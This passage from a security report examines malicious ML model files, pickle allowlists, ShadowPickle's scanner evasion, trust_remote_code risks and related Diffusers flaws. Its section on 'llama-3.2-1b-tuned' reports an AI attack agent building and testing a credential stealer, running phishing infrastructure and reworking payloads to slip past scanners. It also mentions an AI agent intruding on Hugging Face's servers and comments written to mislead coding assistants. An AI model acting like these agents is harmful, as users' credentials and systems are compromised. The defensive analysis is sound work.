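For example, the model class in the made-up library from the first section has one attribute, a tensor, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk. PickleBall adds the model class to the import list and puts the tensor class in the queue. When it reaches the tensor class, it finds the `__reduce__` method and adds the weight-reading function to both lists. That function's only argument is a filename, which is ordinary text, so there is nothing more to analyse. A file for this library can then create a model object and call the weight-reading function, but it can't call a function that runs operating-system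 commands.

Python programmers don't have to declare the type of every attribute, so the analysis can miss a callable that a harmless model needs. When a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall therefore substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many flair models loaded this way because their unlisted parts were leftover training records that the models never used.

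The analysis can also permit too much. Models made with sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, import five callables and call two of them, but PickleBall's lists for that library permit 1,087 imports and 61 calls. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine permitted callables into a working attack, although they know of no case. Earlier attacks exploited hand-written restricted loaders that let a file look up the attributes of permitted objects. Neither PickleBall nor the weights-only unpickler allows this.

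PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and it only has to repeat the analysis when the library changes. Enforcing the lists added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. The baseline was the slower of Python's two pickle machines, which is written in Python instead of C, so the slowdown in everyday use could be larger.

### PickleBall's test

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless models with at least 100 monthly downloads each, made with 16 libraries. They also assembled 84 malicious models. The MalHug and ModelTracer scans had found 82 of these on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. A harmless model passed the test of the weights-only unpickler if it loaded, but with PickleBall it also had to give the same output as it did when loaded without restrictions.

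| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weights-only unpickler | 0 (0%) | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 (0%) | 51 (20.2%) |

One sentence in the paper says ModelScan had no false positives, but the results table and another sentence both give 16. The paper does not explain what caused them.

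ModelScan missed five malicious models because they used callables that were not on its denylist. It missed three others because they loaded a further payload while running, which a static scan did not reveal. The last missed file contained more than one STOP opcode, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. The ordinary pickle machine also stops there, so this file was harmless unless another malicious program loaded the rest of it. Excluding this file, ModelScan missed eight of 83.

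**ModelTracer** checks for system calls on a denylist. Kellas and colleagues attribute its 40 misses to that list, which omits the calls for reading and writing files.

The restricted loaders' errors came from a few libraries:

| Library | Models tested | Blocked by weights-only | Blocked by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 51 | 36 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 14 | 4 |
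| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 0 | 0 |

The weights-only unpickler blocked every model from four libraries and none from the other twelve. Models from those four need callables that PyTorch's list omits. The average false-positive rate of 37.7% is therefore far from the rate for any one library, and mostly reflects how many models the researchers collected from each.

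The two YOLO libraries accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 errors. Some of their models refer to a callable on PickleBall's list by a shortened name that does not match the listed one. This looks fixable. Four models, one from flair and three from PyAnnote, used training records that the analysis had missed. Another PyAnnote model needed a class that the current library keeps only for old files. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly, but PickleBall blocked them from loading another pickle while producing speech.

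To use PickleBall, the researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, because their analysis software could not read certain Python features. For parts of PyTorch that were too complex to analyse, they used the weights-only unpickler's list. PickleBall is promising for library developers, who could publish an allowlist with each release, but ordinary users cannot yet apply it to whatever model they choose.

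The perfect detection scores came from a test with 84 malicious files, so the true miss rate for similar files could still be about 3.5%. More importantly, none of the files tried to defeat an allowlist. Nearly all were ordinary uploads that called well-known dangerous functions, and the other two targeted scanners. The test shows that restricted loaders stop the malware people have found on Hugging Face, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who expects them.

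### How many popular models the default loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues also checked how often the weights-only unpickler would reject models in practice. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and could analyse 1,426. They used Fickling to list the callables in each file and compared these with PyTorch's allowlist. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a callable that was not on the list. Users had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

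The 15.4% figure is a better guide to everyday inconvenience than the test's 37.7%, because the researchers chose the repositories by popularity. For the test, they had deliberately looked for libraries with their own classes, which are the most likely to cause problems. Even 15.4% may somewhat overstate the share of unusable models, because a repository counts if just one file is rejected, and that file might hold training settings that a user doesn't need.

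The 219 repositories needed only 36 different forbidden callables, and a few from NumPy and the Transformers library accounted for most cases. PyTorch could probably reduce the problem considerably by reviewing those few and permitting any that are safe.

### ShadowPickle's test

In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues described ShadowPickle, a set of three attacks that they designed to get past existing defences:

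- **The PyPI attack** uses a little-known package from Python's public index that can run commands. The victim has to install the package.
- **The external-module attack** uses a Python file that comes with the model. The victim has to download it along with the weights.
- **The overwritten-module attack** uses an altered version of a class that scanners and loaders trust, in this case OrderedDict. The victim has to install a package containing the altered class, which then runs any code that the pickle passes to it.

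The PyPI and external-module attacks also require the victim to turn off the weights-only unpickler. The attacker could put instructions for this in the README, where they might not look suspicious because some legitimate models also require it.

The researchers used 3,000 of Hugging Face's most-liked text-generation models as their harmless sample. They made 3,000 malicious files by putting each attack into 1,000 other models. Most payloads were short commands that collect information about a computer, and a few were reverse shells that connected only to the local machine. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's tables.

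| Tool | PyPI attacks caught | External-module attacks caught | Overwritten-module attacks caught | All malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 94.5% |
| Weights-only unpickler | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 10.6% | 0% |

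ModelTracer missed 319 of the 3,000 files. The paper's table gives this as 10.6%, but its text gives 8.4%. The paper also reports a 63% evasion rate for the overwritten-module attack. This is an average across the five tools, so it depends on which tools the researchers tested and doesn't show how likely the attack is to get past any particular one.

Picklescan and ModelScan detected none of the attacks because the attacks avoided every name on their denylists. Picklescan's count of zero detections probably excludes files it gave the milder label "suspicious". The version on Hugging Face gave that label to a PyPI sample and an external-module sample because it did not recognise their imports.

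**Fickling** caught every malicious file, but it also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless ones. Its allowlist omitted several callables that ordinary PyTorch models use and that PyTorch permits. The researchers counted 24 harmless files that crashed Fickling as correctly passed, so the real result is slightly worse than the table shows.

Pradhan and colleagues added PyTorch's permitted callables to Fickling's list. This only reduced the false positives to 2,374, since most of the files still failed another check, though with a less severe label. The change also made Fickling miss all 1,000 overwritten-module attacks, because OrderedDict was now a trusted name.

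ModelTracer missed payloads that only read and printed information, since this involves no system call on its list. It still did better than the static scanners because attackers could change the function name but usually still had to start a program.

The researchers also tested the tools on attacks that others had published. The weights-only unpickler blocked all 57 gadget files from PickleCloak, the search system in the previous section. Picklescan caught seven and ModelScan none. This supports the argument for allowlists more directly than PickleBall's test does, because PickleCloak selected these gadgets for being hard to recognise.

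### The test uploads to Hugging Face

Pradhan and colleagues uploaded only a few clearly labelled samples, because they could not put thousands of malicious files on a public hub. Four of Hugging Face's scanners (JFrog's, Protect AI's, ClamAV and VirusTotal) found nothing in the basic version of any of the three attacks. Picklescan marked the PyPI and external-module samples as suspicious but passed the overwritten-module one.

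The researchers then tried more elaborate payloads, such as ones that waited before acting or checked whether they were in a virtual machine. The results were mostly the same, but ClamAV did flag the samples whose code they had disguised with an obfuscation tool. It recognised the tool, so the disguise made the payload easier to detect.

OpenCSG's scanner never scanned the samples, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models. The uploads included only one or a few files for each attack, which is enough to show that a gap exists but too few to estimate a detection rate.

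The scanners' failure to flag the overwritten-module sample is less serious than it appears, because the model file is harmless on a computer with the real OrderedDict and the hub's scanners could not check which packages a victim had installed. However, the pickle carried the payload as text and passed it to a dictionary class, which would not normally receive Python code. A scanner that examined arguments as well as names could have detected this.

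### Does ShadowPickle defeat the weights-only unpickler?

When Pradhan and colleagues tested the overwritten-module attack, the weights-only unpickler stopped 39 of the 1,000 files, and only because of how those models happened to store their data. After the researchers made a small adjustment, it stopped none. Zhou's flaw, which OSV published more than a year earlier, also let a file run code with the weights-only option on, so the attack was not the first to get past the unpickler, although Pradhan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it was.

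The claim is weak because the victim must first install the attacker's package. A Python package can run code when someone installs or imports it, so an attacker who has persuaded a victim to install one can already steal files or open a reverse shell without a pickle. The weights-only unpickler is designed to let a file call only permitted functions, not to protect a computer where somebody has replaced those functions. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude tampering with trusted libraries from the attacks that PickleBall should stop, and most security tools rely on a similar assumption.

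An attacker may still prefer to split the attack between a package and a model file, because each half then looks less suspicious. The package contains an odd version of a common class but no stolen passwords or network addresses, and the model file names only trusted callables. A package scanner and a model scanner might each pass the part they check. Installing packages for a model is also normal. Pradhan and colleagues found a `requirements.txt` file, which lists packages to install, in only 31 (about 1%) of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, though other repositories may give such instructions in the README.

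So the attack is a real danger to users, but it is weak evidence about the loader's quality. In the two ShadowPickle attacks that did not replace a trusted class, the loader stopped all 2,000 files, and the victim would have had to switch it off for the attacks to work.

Pradhan and colleagues propose that the loader check whether Python's standard modules are in their usual folder. With this check, the loader caught all 3,000 malicious files and blocked no additional harmless ones. The check would stop the attack as they built it, but a package that can replace OrderedDict could probably interfere with the check too. They also recommend scanning the packages that a repository asks people to install, which deals with the problem earlier.

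### Why the two tests disagree

ModelScan looked much better than ModelTracer at catching malware in PickleBall's test, and much worse in ShadowPickle's:

| Tool | Missed in PickleBall's test | Missed in ShadowPickle's test | Harmless flagged in PickleBall's test | Harmless flagged in ShadowPickle's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 100% | 6.3% | 0% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
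| Weights-only unpickler | 0% | 32.0% | 37.7% | 1.8% |

Most of the difference in misses comes from the malicious files used in each test. PickleBall's collection consisted mainly of real uploads that called familiar functions, which ModelScan's denylist covers. Scanners had originally found those uploads, so the collection probably left out malware that is hard for scanners to detect. ShadowPickle's files were designed to avoid the denylist. ModelTracer did better on ShadowPickle's files because most of their payloads ran commands, which it monitors, while many in PickleBall's collection only read or wrote files.

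Pradhan and colleagues ran ModelScan and Picklescan on 85 malicious files from MalHug's collection, and each scanner caught 84. Both therefore work well against the kind of malware already found on Hugging Face, but they fail against an attacker who studies their lists.

ModelTracer caught 63 of those 85 files (74%), compared with 52% in PickleBall's test, even though that test also used files that MalHug had found. The two collections were not identical, and the teams' computers may also have affected the results, since a payload may need a particular operating system or library.

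The harmless samples differed just as much. Pradhan and colleagues used popular text-generation models, which usually store plain weights, so the weights-only unpickler blocked only 1.8% of them. They also discarded any model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Those scanners include the hub's versions of Picklescan and Guardian, which comes from the same company as ModelScan. This removed the models most likely to cause false alarms, so the result of zero false alarms for Picklescan and ModelScan was almost certain in advance.

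ModelTracer flagged none of ShadowPickle's 3,000 harmless models, but this result may understate how often it flags harmless files on the hub. In its developers' own scan, described in an earlier section, the harmless files it flagged came to about 0.56% of the models. At that rate, it would have flagged about 17 of ShadowPickle's harmless models. Its developers may have corrected the problem, or the popular text models in ShadowPickle's sample may not include the kind of file that causes it.

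### What the error rates would mean for a million models

A scanner on a public hub examines far more harmless models than malicious ones, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a hub has 1,000,000 models and 130 of them are malicious, which matches the rate that MalHug found. ModelScan's results in PickleBall's test would then work out as follows:

- It catches 89.3% of the 130 malicious models, which gives about 116 true alerts.
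- It flags 6.3% of the 999,870 harmless models, which gives about 63,000 false alerts.

Only about one alert in 550 would be real. The estimate of 63,000 false alerts is probably too high for an actual hub, because the 6.3% rate comes from pickle models and many models use other formats. But even if half of the models could never trigger an alert, there would still be more than 30,000 false ones.

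By contrast, ModelScan flagged none of the 3,000 models in ShadowPickle's harmless sample. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, because when a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

| Assumed false-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3%, as in PickleBall's test | 116 | About 63,000 | 0.2% |
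| 0.1%, the most that ShadowPickle's zero allows | 116 | About 1,000 | 10% |
| Exactly 0% | 116 | 0 | 100% |

A sample of 3,000 harmless models is therefore too small to show whether most of a scanner's alerts would be real. For half of ModelScan's alerts to be real, it could flag at most about one in 8,600 harmless models. To confirm a rate that low, researchers would need to test about 26,000 harmless models, including any that other scanners had flagged, and get no false alarms.

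The table's figures also apply only if the 130 malicious models resemble those in PickleBall's collection. If they all used ShadowPickle's methods instead, ModelScan would detect none of them.

Restricted loaders have a similar problem, but it affects users instead of the hub's security team. If the weights-only unpickler blocked all 130 malicious models and 1.8% of the harmless ones, it would block about 18,000 harmless models, and fewer than one in a hundred blocked models would be malicious. A user who sees the error and assumes the model is safe would nearly always be right, and may get used to setting `weights_only=False`. PickleBall's main advantage is that it could make such errors rarer for users of libraries like flair, giving them less reason to turn the protection off.

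## Custom code in model repositories and trust_remote_code

A restricted loader limits what a weight file can do, but it does not check the Python files in the same repository. If the user sets `trust_remote_code`, those files can run before the library reads any weights. A repository can therefore be dangerous even if its weights are harmless or it has none.

### Why a configuration file is not enough

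Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads language models and many others, builds a model from code and a configuration file. The code is in a Python file called the modeling file, and it defines the model's layers and the calculations inside them. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the code uses the settings in the configuration file to build a model with random weights, and the library then loads the trained weights into it.

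Transformers already includes the modeling files for well-known architectures. Small and large Llama models use the same class with different settings, so their repositories only need to supply settings and weights.

A configuration file is not enough when a model uses a new architecture. If a research group finds a better way to represent the order of words in a sentence, the file can name the method and give its settings, but an older copy of Transformers has no code for the calculation. Without the group's code, every user would have to write their own. Siddiq and colleagues give this example and others, including new attention mechanisms (the parts of a language model that relate words to each other) and optimisations for particular hardware.

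The repository for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, includes a custom Python file that defines the model's configuration class. Siddiq and colleagues give an example in which a user runs this code by loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True`.

### From the call to the running code

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows model authors how to publish custom code, using an image-recognition network as the example. The author writes the classes, registers them with Transformers and uploads everything together. Registration adds an `auto_map` entry to the model's `config.json`. This entry links a general class such as `AutoModel`, which users call without knowing the architecture, to a particular class in the author's Python file.

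A user then loads the model by calling `from_pretrained` with the repository's name:

1. Transformers downloads `config.json`. This is plain JSON text, so nothing runs yet.
2. It finds the `auto_map` entry, which gives the name of a Python file and a class inside it.
3. It checks whether the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. The option is off by default, and a model that depends on custom code will not load without it.
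4. If the user has given permission, it fetches the Python file and puts it in a cache folder on the user's machine.
5. It imports the cached file and picks out the class. The source code that Hugging Face publishes shows that it does this with Python's ordinary import function.
6. It creates the model from that class, which runs the class's setup code, and then loads the weights.

An attacker's code can run in step 5 or step 6. Python executes a modeling file's top-level statements when it imports the file. In a normal file, nearly all of these are definitions, which do nothing until other code calls them. An attacker can add any command at the top level, and it runs with all the rights of the user's account. Siddiq and colleagues found no model hub that comprehensively isolates custom code while a model loads.

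Other programs use the same mechanism. vLLM, which companies use to serve language models to many people at once, has a function that wraps the Transformers one. Turning the option on in a server's settings lets code from a model repository run on a machine that may hold far more valuable credentials than a researcher's laptop.

### What pinning a revision protects against

The owner of a repository can change its code after a user has read it. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, `from_pretrained` uses the repository's `main` branch by default, so a user can later load new code without noticing. The `revision` setting lets the user choose a branch, a tag or a single commit. Owners can move branches and tags, so the safe choice is the commit's hash, which always refers to the same files. Hugging Face recommends this as an extra layer of security for custom models.

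Pinning helps most when an attacker takes over a trusted account, one of three situations that Siddiq and colleagues consider. Users who pinned an earlier commit keep running the old code, while everyone else gets the attacker's version. In the second, an attacker copies a popular model, adds a payload and publishes it as an improved version. Pinning doesn't help because the code was malicious from its first commit. The third is tampering with the files during download or in the local cache. A commit hash is little help if another program changes the cached file afterwards.

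Pinning a model's revision does not pin its custom code if an `auto_map` entry points to a class in a different repository, so vLLM's function accepts a separate `code_revision` in addition to `revision`. Pinned code can also download new instructions when it runs. The loader script that HiddenLayer found in the fake Privacy Filter repository did this.

A user who pins a commit without reading the code has only made sure that the same unread code runs each time.

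### How many repositories have custom code

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2,107,935 repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub contained custom code, because those platforms distribute models as code.

The count of 36,697 models includes any repository that had the hub's `custom_code` tag or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries commonly use. Even an empty `__init__.py` was enough. Some of these models may load without their Python files, so the share that needs custom code is probably lower than 1.74%.

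The hub has grown a lot since then. Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. If the share with custom code has stayed the same, about 57,000 of those repositories have it.

A few dozen new custom-code repositories appeared on Hugging Face each month in late 2022. The monthly number reached 3,405 in January 2025, peaked at 4,898 in April, and fell to 1,258 in August. More than one in eight of all custom-code repositories on the site date from April 2025, so the peak is a poor guide to the long-term trend.

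Siddiq and colleagues connect the January surge with DeepSeek-R1 and the April one with Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. DeepSeek-R1 is a plausible cause because it came with custom code that people would have copied along with the model. The explanation for April is weaker because Qwen 3 came out on 29 April, so it had two days to affect that month's total. They also partly attribute the April surge to conversions to GGUF, a format that does not need Python files. They matched dates and did not trace the new repositories back to these models.

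The total of about 45,000 repositories with custom code across all five platforms probably includes duplicates. On OpenCSG, 4,876 of the 6,165 such repositories appeared in June and August 2024, when the platform introduced a feature for copying repositories from other sites.

The share of repositories that contain custom code is also a poor measure of how many people run it, because most repositories on the hub get few downloads, while a model like DeepSeek-R1 reaches a very large audience. Nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face models with custom code generate text, and new architectures attract the most attention in that category.

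### What code analysis found

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of which, such as training scripts, play no part in loading. Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that a library would import and traced which other functions and files those could reach, which left 67,009 files. They then ran three programs that look for insecure code, along with YARA, which searches for text or byte patterns that analysts have written to identify known malware and file types.

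The results for Hugging Face were as follows:

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common hit | Share of the tool's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | An `assert` statement | 78% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A comparison that might reveal a secret through its timing | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D-drawing file format | 83% |

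Hardly any of this points to malware. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false, and model developers use it for checks such as whether two layers have matching sizes. Bandit warns about `assert` statements because Python can skip them in optimised mode, which matters if a programmer relies on one for security, but using them in a modeling file is a coding habit. Mixing NumPy with PyTorch affects speed and compatibility more than security.

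Hard-coded passwords were Bandit's second most common category on Hugging Face, with 10,097 hits. Some of these may be false positives, because Bandit identifies passwords by variable name and "token" is one of the names it looks for. In language-model code, a token is a fragment of text, and tokenizer files contain many variables with "token" in their names. The same confusion could explain many of CodeQL's 34,132 timing alerts, since code that compares two text tokens looks much like code that compares two access tokens.

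Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier result that Bandit is right about 91% of the time, but a correct warning doesn't necessarily mean a file is unsafe. For example, Bandit can correctly report an `assert` statement in a completely safe file.

Besides the drawing format, YARA's most common matches were for two rules that look for code that detects virtual machines, each rule covering a different kind. Malware uses such code to avoid researchers. However, some harmless text common to many files probably triggered both rules, since each matched exactly 1,260 times and their counts were also equal to each other on ModelScope and on PyTorch Hub. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the YARA results as signs of particular file types and environments, and they report no confirmed malware.

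Semgrep found 1,557 places where PyTorch code used pickle and 494 where a program used `eval`. These are weaknesses in code whose developers probably meant no harm. For instance, a modeling file that opens a pickle without the weights-only option could run a payload that someone else had put in the weights. Custom code can turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, and the user may believe it is still on.

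PyTorch Hub had the most worrying results for its size. Bandit flagged 12 of its 26 repositories, most often for running operating-system commands in a way that an attacker might exploit. With so few repositories, though, a handful of authors with the same habit could account for most of the hits.

The study measures how carefully people write custom code. It gives no rate of malicious code to compare with MalHug's 13 malicious models per 100,000, because nobody reviewed the flagged files for malicious intent the way MalHug's researchers did.

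### The stealer that robbed its own maker

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which looked like a small language model based on Meta's Llama. JFrog found a credential stealer in its files and described the case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's report on that post, JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX built, uploaded and tested the model. ARTEX is an attack tool, and in this case it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

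The agent had put the same payload in two pickle files and in Python files that an `auto_map` entry pointed to. It had also put a separate attack in the chat template. PyTorch's default loader blocks the pickles, and Transformers blocks the template attack by rendering chat templates in a restricted environment. On an up-to-date machine using Transformers, the custom code was therefore the only attack that could still work, and it required the user to set `trust_remote_code=True`.

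The payload collected passwords and keys from the settings of the machine's running programs, along with the access token that a server uses inside Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It also recorded details of the hardware and network. It then uploaded the data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, rather than sending it to a server the attacker ran. A company's firewall would probably allow the connection, because a machine that loads models has a good reason to contact Hugging Face.

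The payload first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, in a successful test on the agent's own machine. The agent published its own OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog learned from these that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of relays that disguise where traffic comes from.

The operator then uploaded nine malformed repositories from the account to probe how a tokenizer loads. Five hours after publishing the first model, the operator published another, `mistral-7b-utterance`, under a new account name. It had no weights, so there was no pickle for a scanner to examine. It relied on custom code, which runs before a library looks for weights. The hub showed no warning for it. The payload searched for model folders, databases and messaging services that suggested a particular kind of model-serving system, so the operator may have had a specific target.

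Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found nothing in the two places set up to receive stolen data and knows of no real victim.

The attack achieved little, but it shows how easy this method has become. The agent produced an improved version in an afternoon, mainly by leaving out the parts that scanners are good at finding. A knowledgeable user could still have spotted a flaw in both models. Transformers already has classes for Llama and Mistral models, so an ordinary fine-tuned version of either doesn't need custom code. A repository that lists a familiar architecture but still requires `trust_remote_code` deserves suspicion.

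ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from uploading to it. This would have stopped the theft even after the payload ran, and few model servers need to upload anything.

### What scanners do with Python files

The malware and model scanners that Siddiq and colleagues ran on this load-time code found nothing, but that is weak evidence that the code was clean. Most of these scanners mainly inspect serialized models, and ClamAV has no signature for a newly written script. Hugging Face also runs TruffleHog, which searches uploads for passwords and keys published by mistake.

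Picklescan can treat an unfamiliar import as suspicious because a weight file needs very few imports. A modeling file is supposed to contain code, and legitimate code opens files, downloads data and sometimes calls `eval`. A hub that warned about every repository whose code does any of these things would flag harmless repositories and repeat the problem with Picklescan's "suspicious" label.

A better test is what the code does with the data it reads. The agent's payload read secrets from the machine and then uploaded them, and a modeling file has no legitimate reason to do both. MalHug's taint analysis, which helped find the malicious dataset scripts, looks for this kind of connection. A hub could run the same analysis on models. The workload would be modest, since all five platforms combined had only 67,009 relevant files. If the analysis wrongly flagged one file in a thousand, a security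 team would have to review about 67 harmless files.

This would not catch everything. A Python program can determine at runtime what it imports or calls, which can defeat both MalHug's analysis and the tracing that Siddiq and colleagues used. An attacker can also publish a short loader that fetches the real payload later. JFrog has published two YARA rules for the agent's stealer, but they have the same weakness as ClamAV's signatures.

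### When the option was off and the code still ran

All of this assumes that custom code runs only when the user allows it, but a flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, could let a repository's code run even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off or explicitly set it to `False`. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-44513 and rates its severity at 8.8.

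The developers had put the check inside the function that downloads a model. Loading could take other routes, and the check failed on three of them:

| What the user loaded | Why the check failed |
|---|---|
| A model from one repository, with pipeline code from a second | The check examined the first repository's files, but the code came from the second |
| A model already on the user's disk, with pipeline code from the hub | The library skipped the download function, and the check with it |
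| A model already on the user's disk that included custom components | The library skipped the download function here too |

(A pipeline is the code that connects the parts of an image generator.)

The first two required the user or their software to name the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline. Somebody who does that has chosen to use a stranger's code, though they might reasonably have expected the library to refuse it. The third is more troubling because it affected careful users. A user could download a repository, look at the weights, leave the option off and load the folder from disk, and the custom components would still run without a warning.

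Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaw by moving the check to the function that fetches each Python module. All three routes must call that function before importing custom code, so they now end in an error. The advisory came out on 7 May 2026 and covers every earlier version. Its advice for people who cannot upgrade is to search a local copy for unexpected Python files before loading it.

*CVE-2026-44827*, by the update-management software vendor Action1, covers two more Diffusers flaws with the same root cause. One involved a repository file with a particular name, and the other changes to files already in the cache. Working demonstrations of both are public. Action1 knew of no verified public exploitation of CVE-2026-44513.

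The cause resembles the differences between Picklescan and PyTorch. The check was separate from the loading code, so a file could be loaded without being checked. The fix in Diffusers works for the same reason that a restricted loader does, because the check now happens during loading. The safety of the default setting therefore depends on the installed version, and an organisation that forbids `trust_remote_code` but still runs an old copy of Diffusers has less protection than its policy suggests.

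### Removing the feature from datasets

Hugging Face's datasets library, which loads training and test data, ran the kind of loading script that MalHug checked. The company later required users to enable `trust_remote_code` to run these scripts, as it does for custom code in models. Version 4.0.0, released in 2025, removed support for both the scripts and the option.

The scripts had already caused trouble on the hub itself, where Hugging Face ran them on its own servers to show previews of many datasets in the browser. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a staff member said the company had turned off previews for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing them. The recommended alternative was to publish the data in a standard format such as CSV or Parquet, which holds a table and no code.

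Removing support for dataset loading scripts broke existing projects. In *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, a user asked for help because that command no longer loaded CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text for testing whether a program can find names. The answer was to load a copy that somebody had republished without the script. This is easy for a popular dataset, but users of an obscure one whose author has moved on may have to convert it themselves.

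The other common advice is to install a version older than 4.0.0, which brings back support for the scripts. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user who hit the new error learned of this quick workaround. Some people will presumably stay on old versions for years and also miss later security fixes. In a request on the library's issue tracker, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, another user asked the developers to restore the option, arguing that leaving it off by default was a good balance.

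Even so, removing the scripts looks like the right decision. A script usually converts somebody's files into a table, and the author can do that once and upload the result, so nobody else needs the script. Removing it also protects people who would have agreed to run it without reading it.

Some systems that process datasets can remain vulnerable even after a library removes scripts. In July 2026, a malicious dataset gave an intruder code execution on Hugging Face's own servers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

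The same solution would have much bigger drawbacks for models. A dataset needs no code of its own once it is stored as a table, but a model has to run code every time someone uses it, and a new architecture needs new code. That code can move from the repository into Transformers, where maintainers review it, but this takes time and they cannot accept every experiment.

### Is permission enough?

The main argument for `trust_remote_code` is that it lets people use a new architecture the day researchers publish it. Without the option, many would install the author's package or copy the code from GitHub, and the same code would run with the same permissions. A ban on custom code in model repositories could therefore move the risk without reducing it, and users would lose the record of changes that lets them pin the code to a specific version.

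Transformers also runs a repository's custom code only if the user explicitly sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and the setting's name is a much clearer warning than most software gives. A pickle, by contrast, can run a payload when the user thinks they are only opening a file of numbers.

The objection to `trust_remote_code` is that people agree to it without knowing what they are allowing. The setting appears in the same line that downloads the model, so a user can easily give permission before seeing the code. It is also all or nothing, so a user can't allow a calculation but forbid network access. Siddiq and colleagues note that Hugging Face displays a banner about the option, but that the code examples on model pages have no such warning beside them. Someone who copies an example also copies the permission. In discussions the researchers collected, some developers thought the option only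 allowed the library to read metadata.

This objection is strong, but it applies more to how people use the option than to the option itself. Reading the code is usually practical. The 67,009 relevant files came from about 46,000 repositories, an average of about one and a half files each. A programmer who knows what a modeling file normally looks like could check most repositories for network connections and system commands in a few minutes, though finding a well-hidden payload would take longer. Coding assistants can help, but comments in the file may be written to mislead them.

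Most people will not review the code for every model, and a company should not depend on them doing so. Siddiq and colleagues want platforms to run untrusted custom code in a sandbox by default. Users can already do something similar by loading the model in a container without stored credentials or internet access. The agent's stealer would have found little to steal there and had no way to send it out. This is inconvenient because the user has to download the files beforehand and give the container access to the graphics processor, but it limits the damage even when nobody has understood the code.

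Users rarely have a reason to risk running a repository's custom code if Transformers already supports the model's architecture. When the architecture is new, it makes sense to have one person read the code, pin that commit for everyone else, and switch to the library's own version once it is available.

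## What safetensors prevents and how widely it is used

A safetensors file holds a model's weights and no instructions for rebuilding them, so a program can read it without running anything the uploader wrote. This prevents the method of attack that almost all known malicious models on Hugging Face have used. The format doesn't protect against other files in a repository, though, and in March 2025 almost half of the hub's popular repositories still contained pickle files.

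### The layout, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the library that reads and writes the format, divides a file into three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes hold the header, which is JSON text. For each tensor it gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and two offsets that mark where the tensor's data begins and ends in the third part.
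3. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves, one tensor after another.

The header may also contain an entry called `__metadata__` for notes, such as which machine-learning library made the file. Every value in it must be plain text.

Take a tensor called "weight" with two rows and three columns, which holds six 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the six take 24. The header for this file is:

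`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

That is 62 characters. The library adds two spaces to make the length a multiple of 8, which gives a file of 96 bytes:

| Position in the file | Contents | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the header's length | 8 |
| 8 to 71 | The header and its two spaces | 64 |
| 72 to 95 | The six numbers, row by row | 24 |

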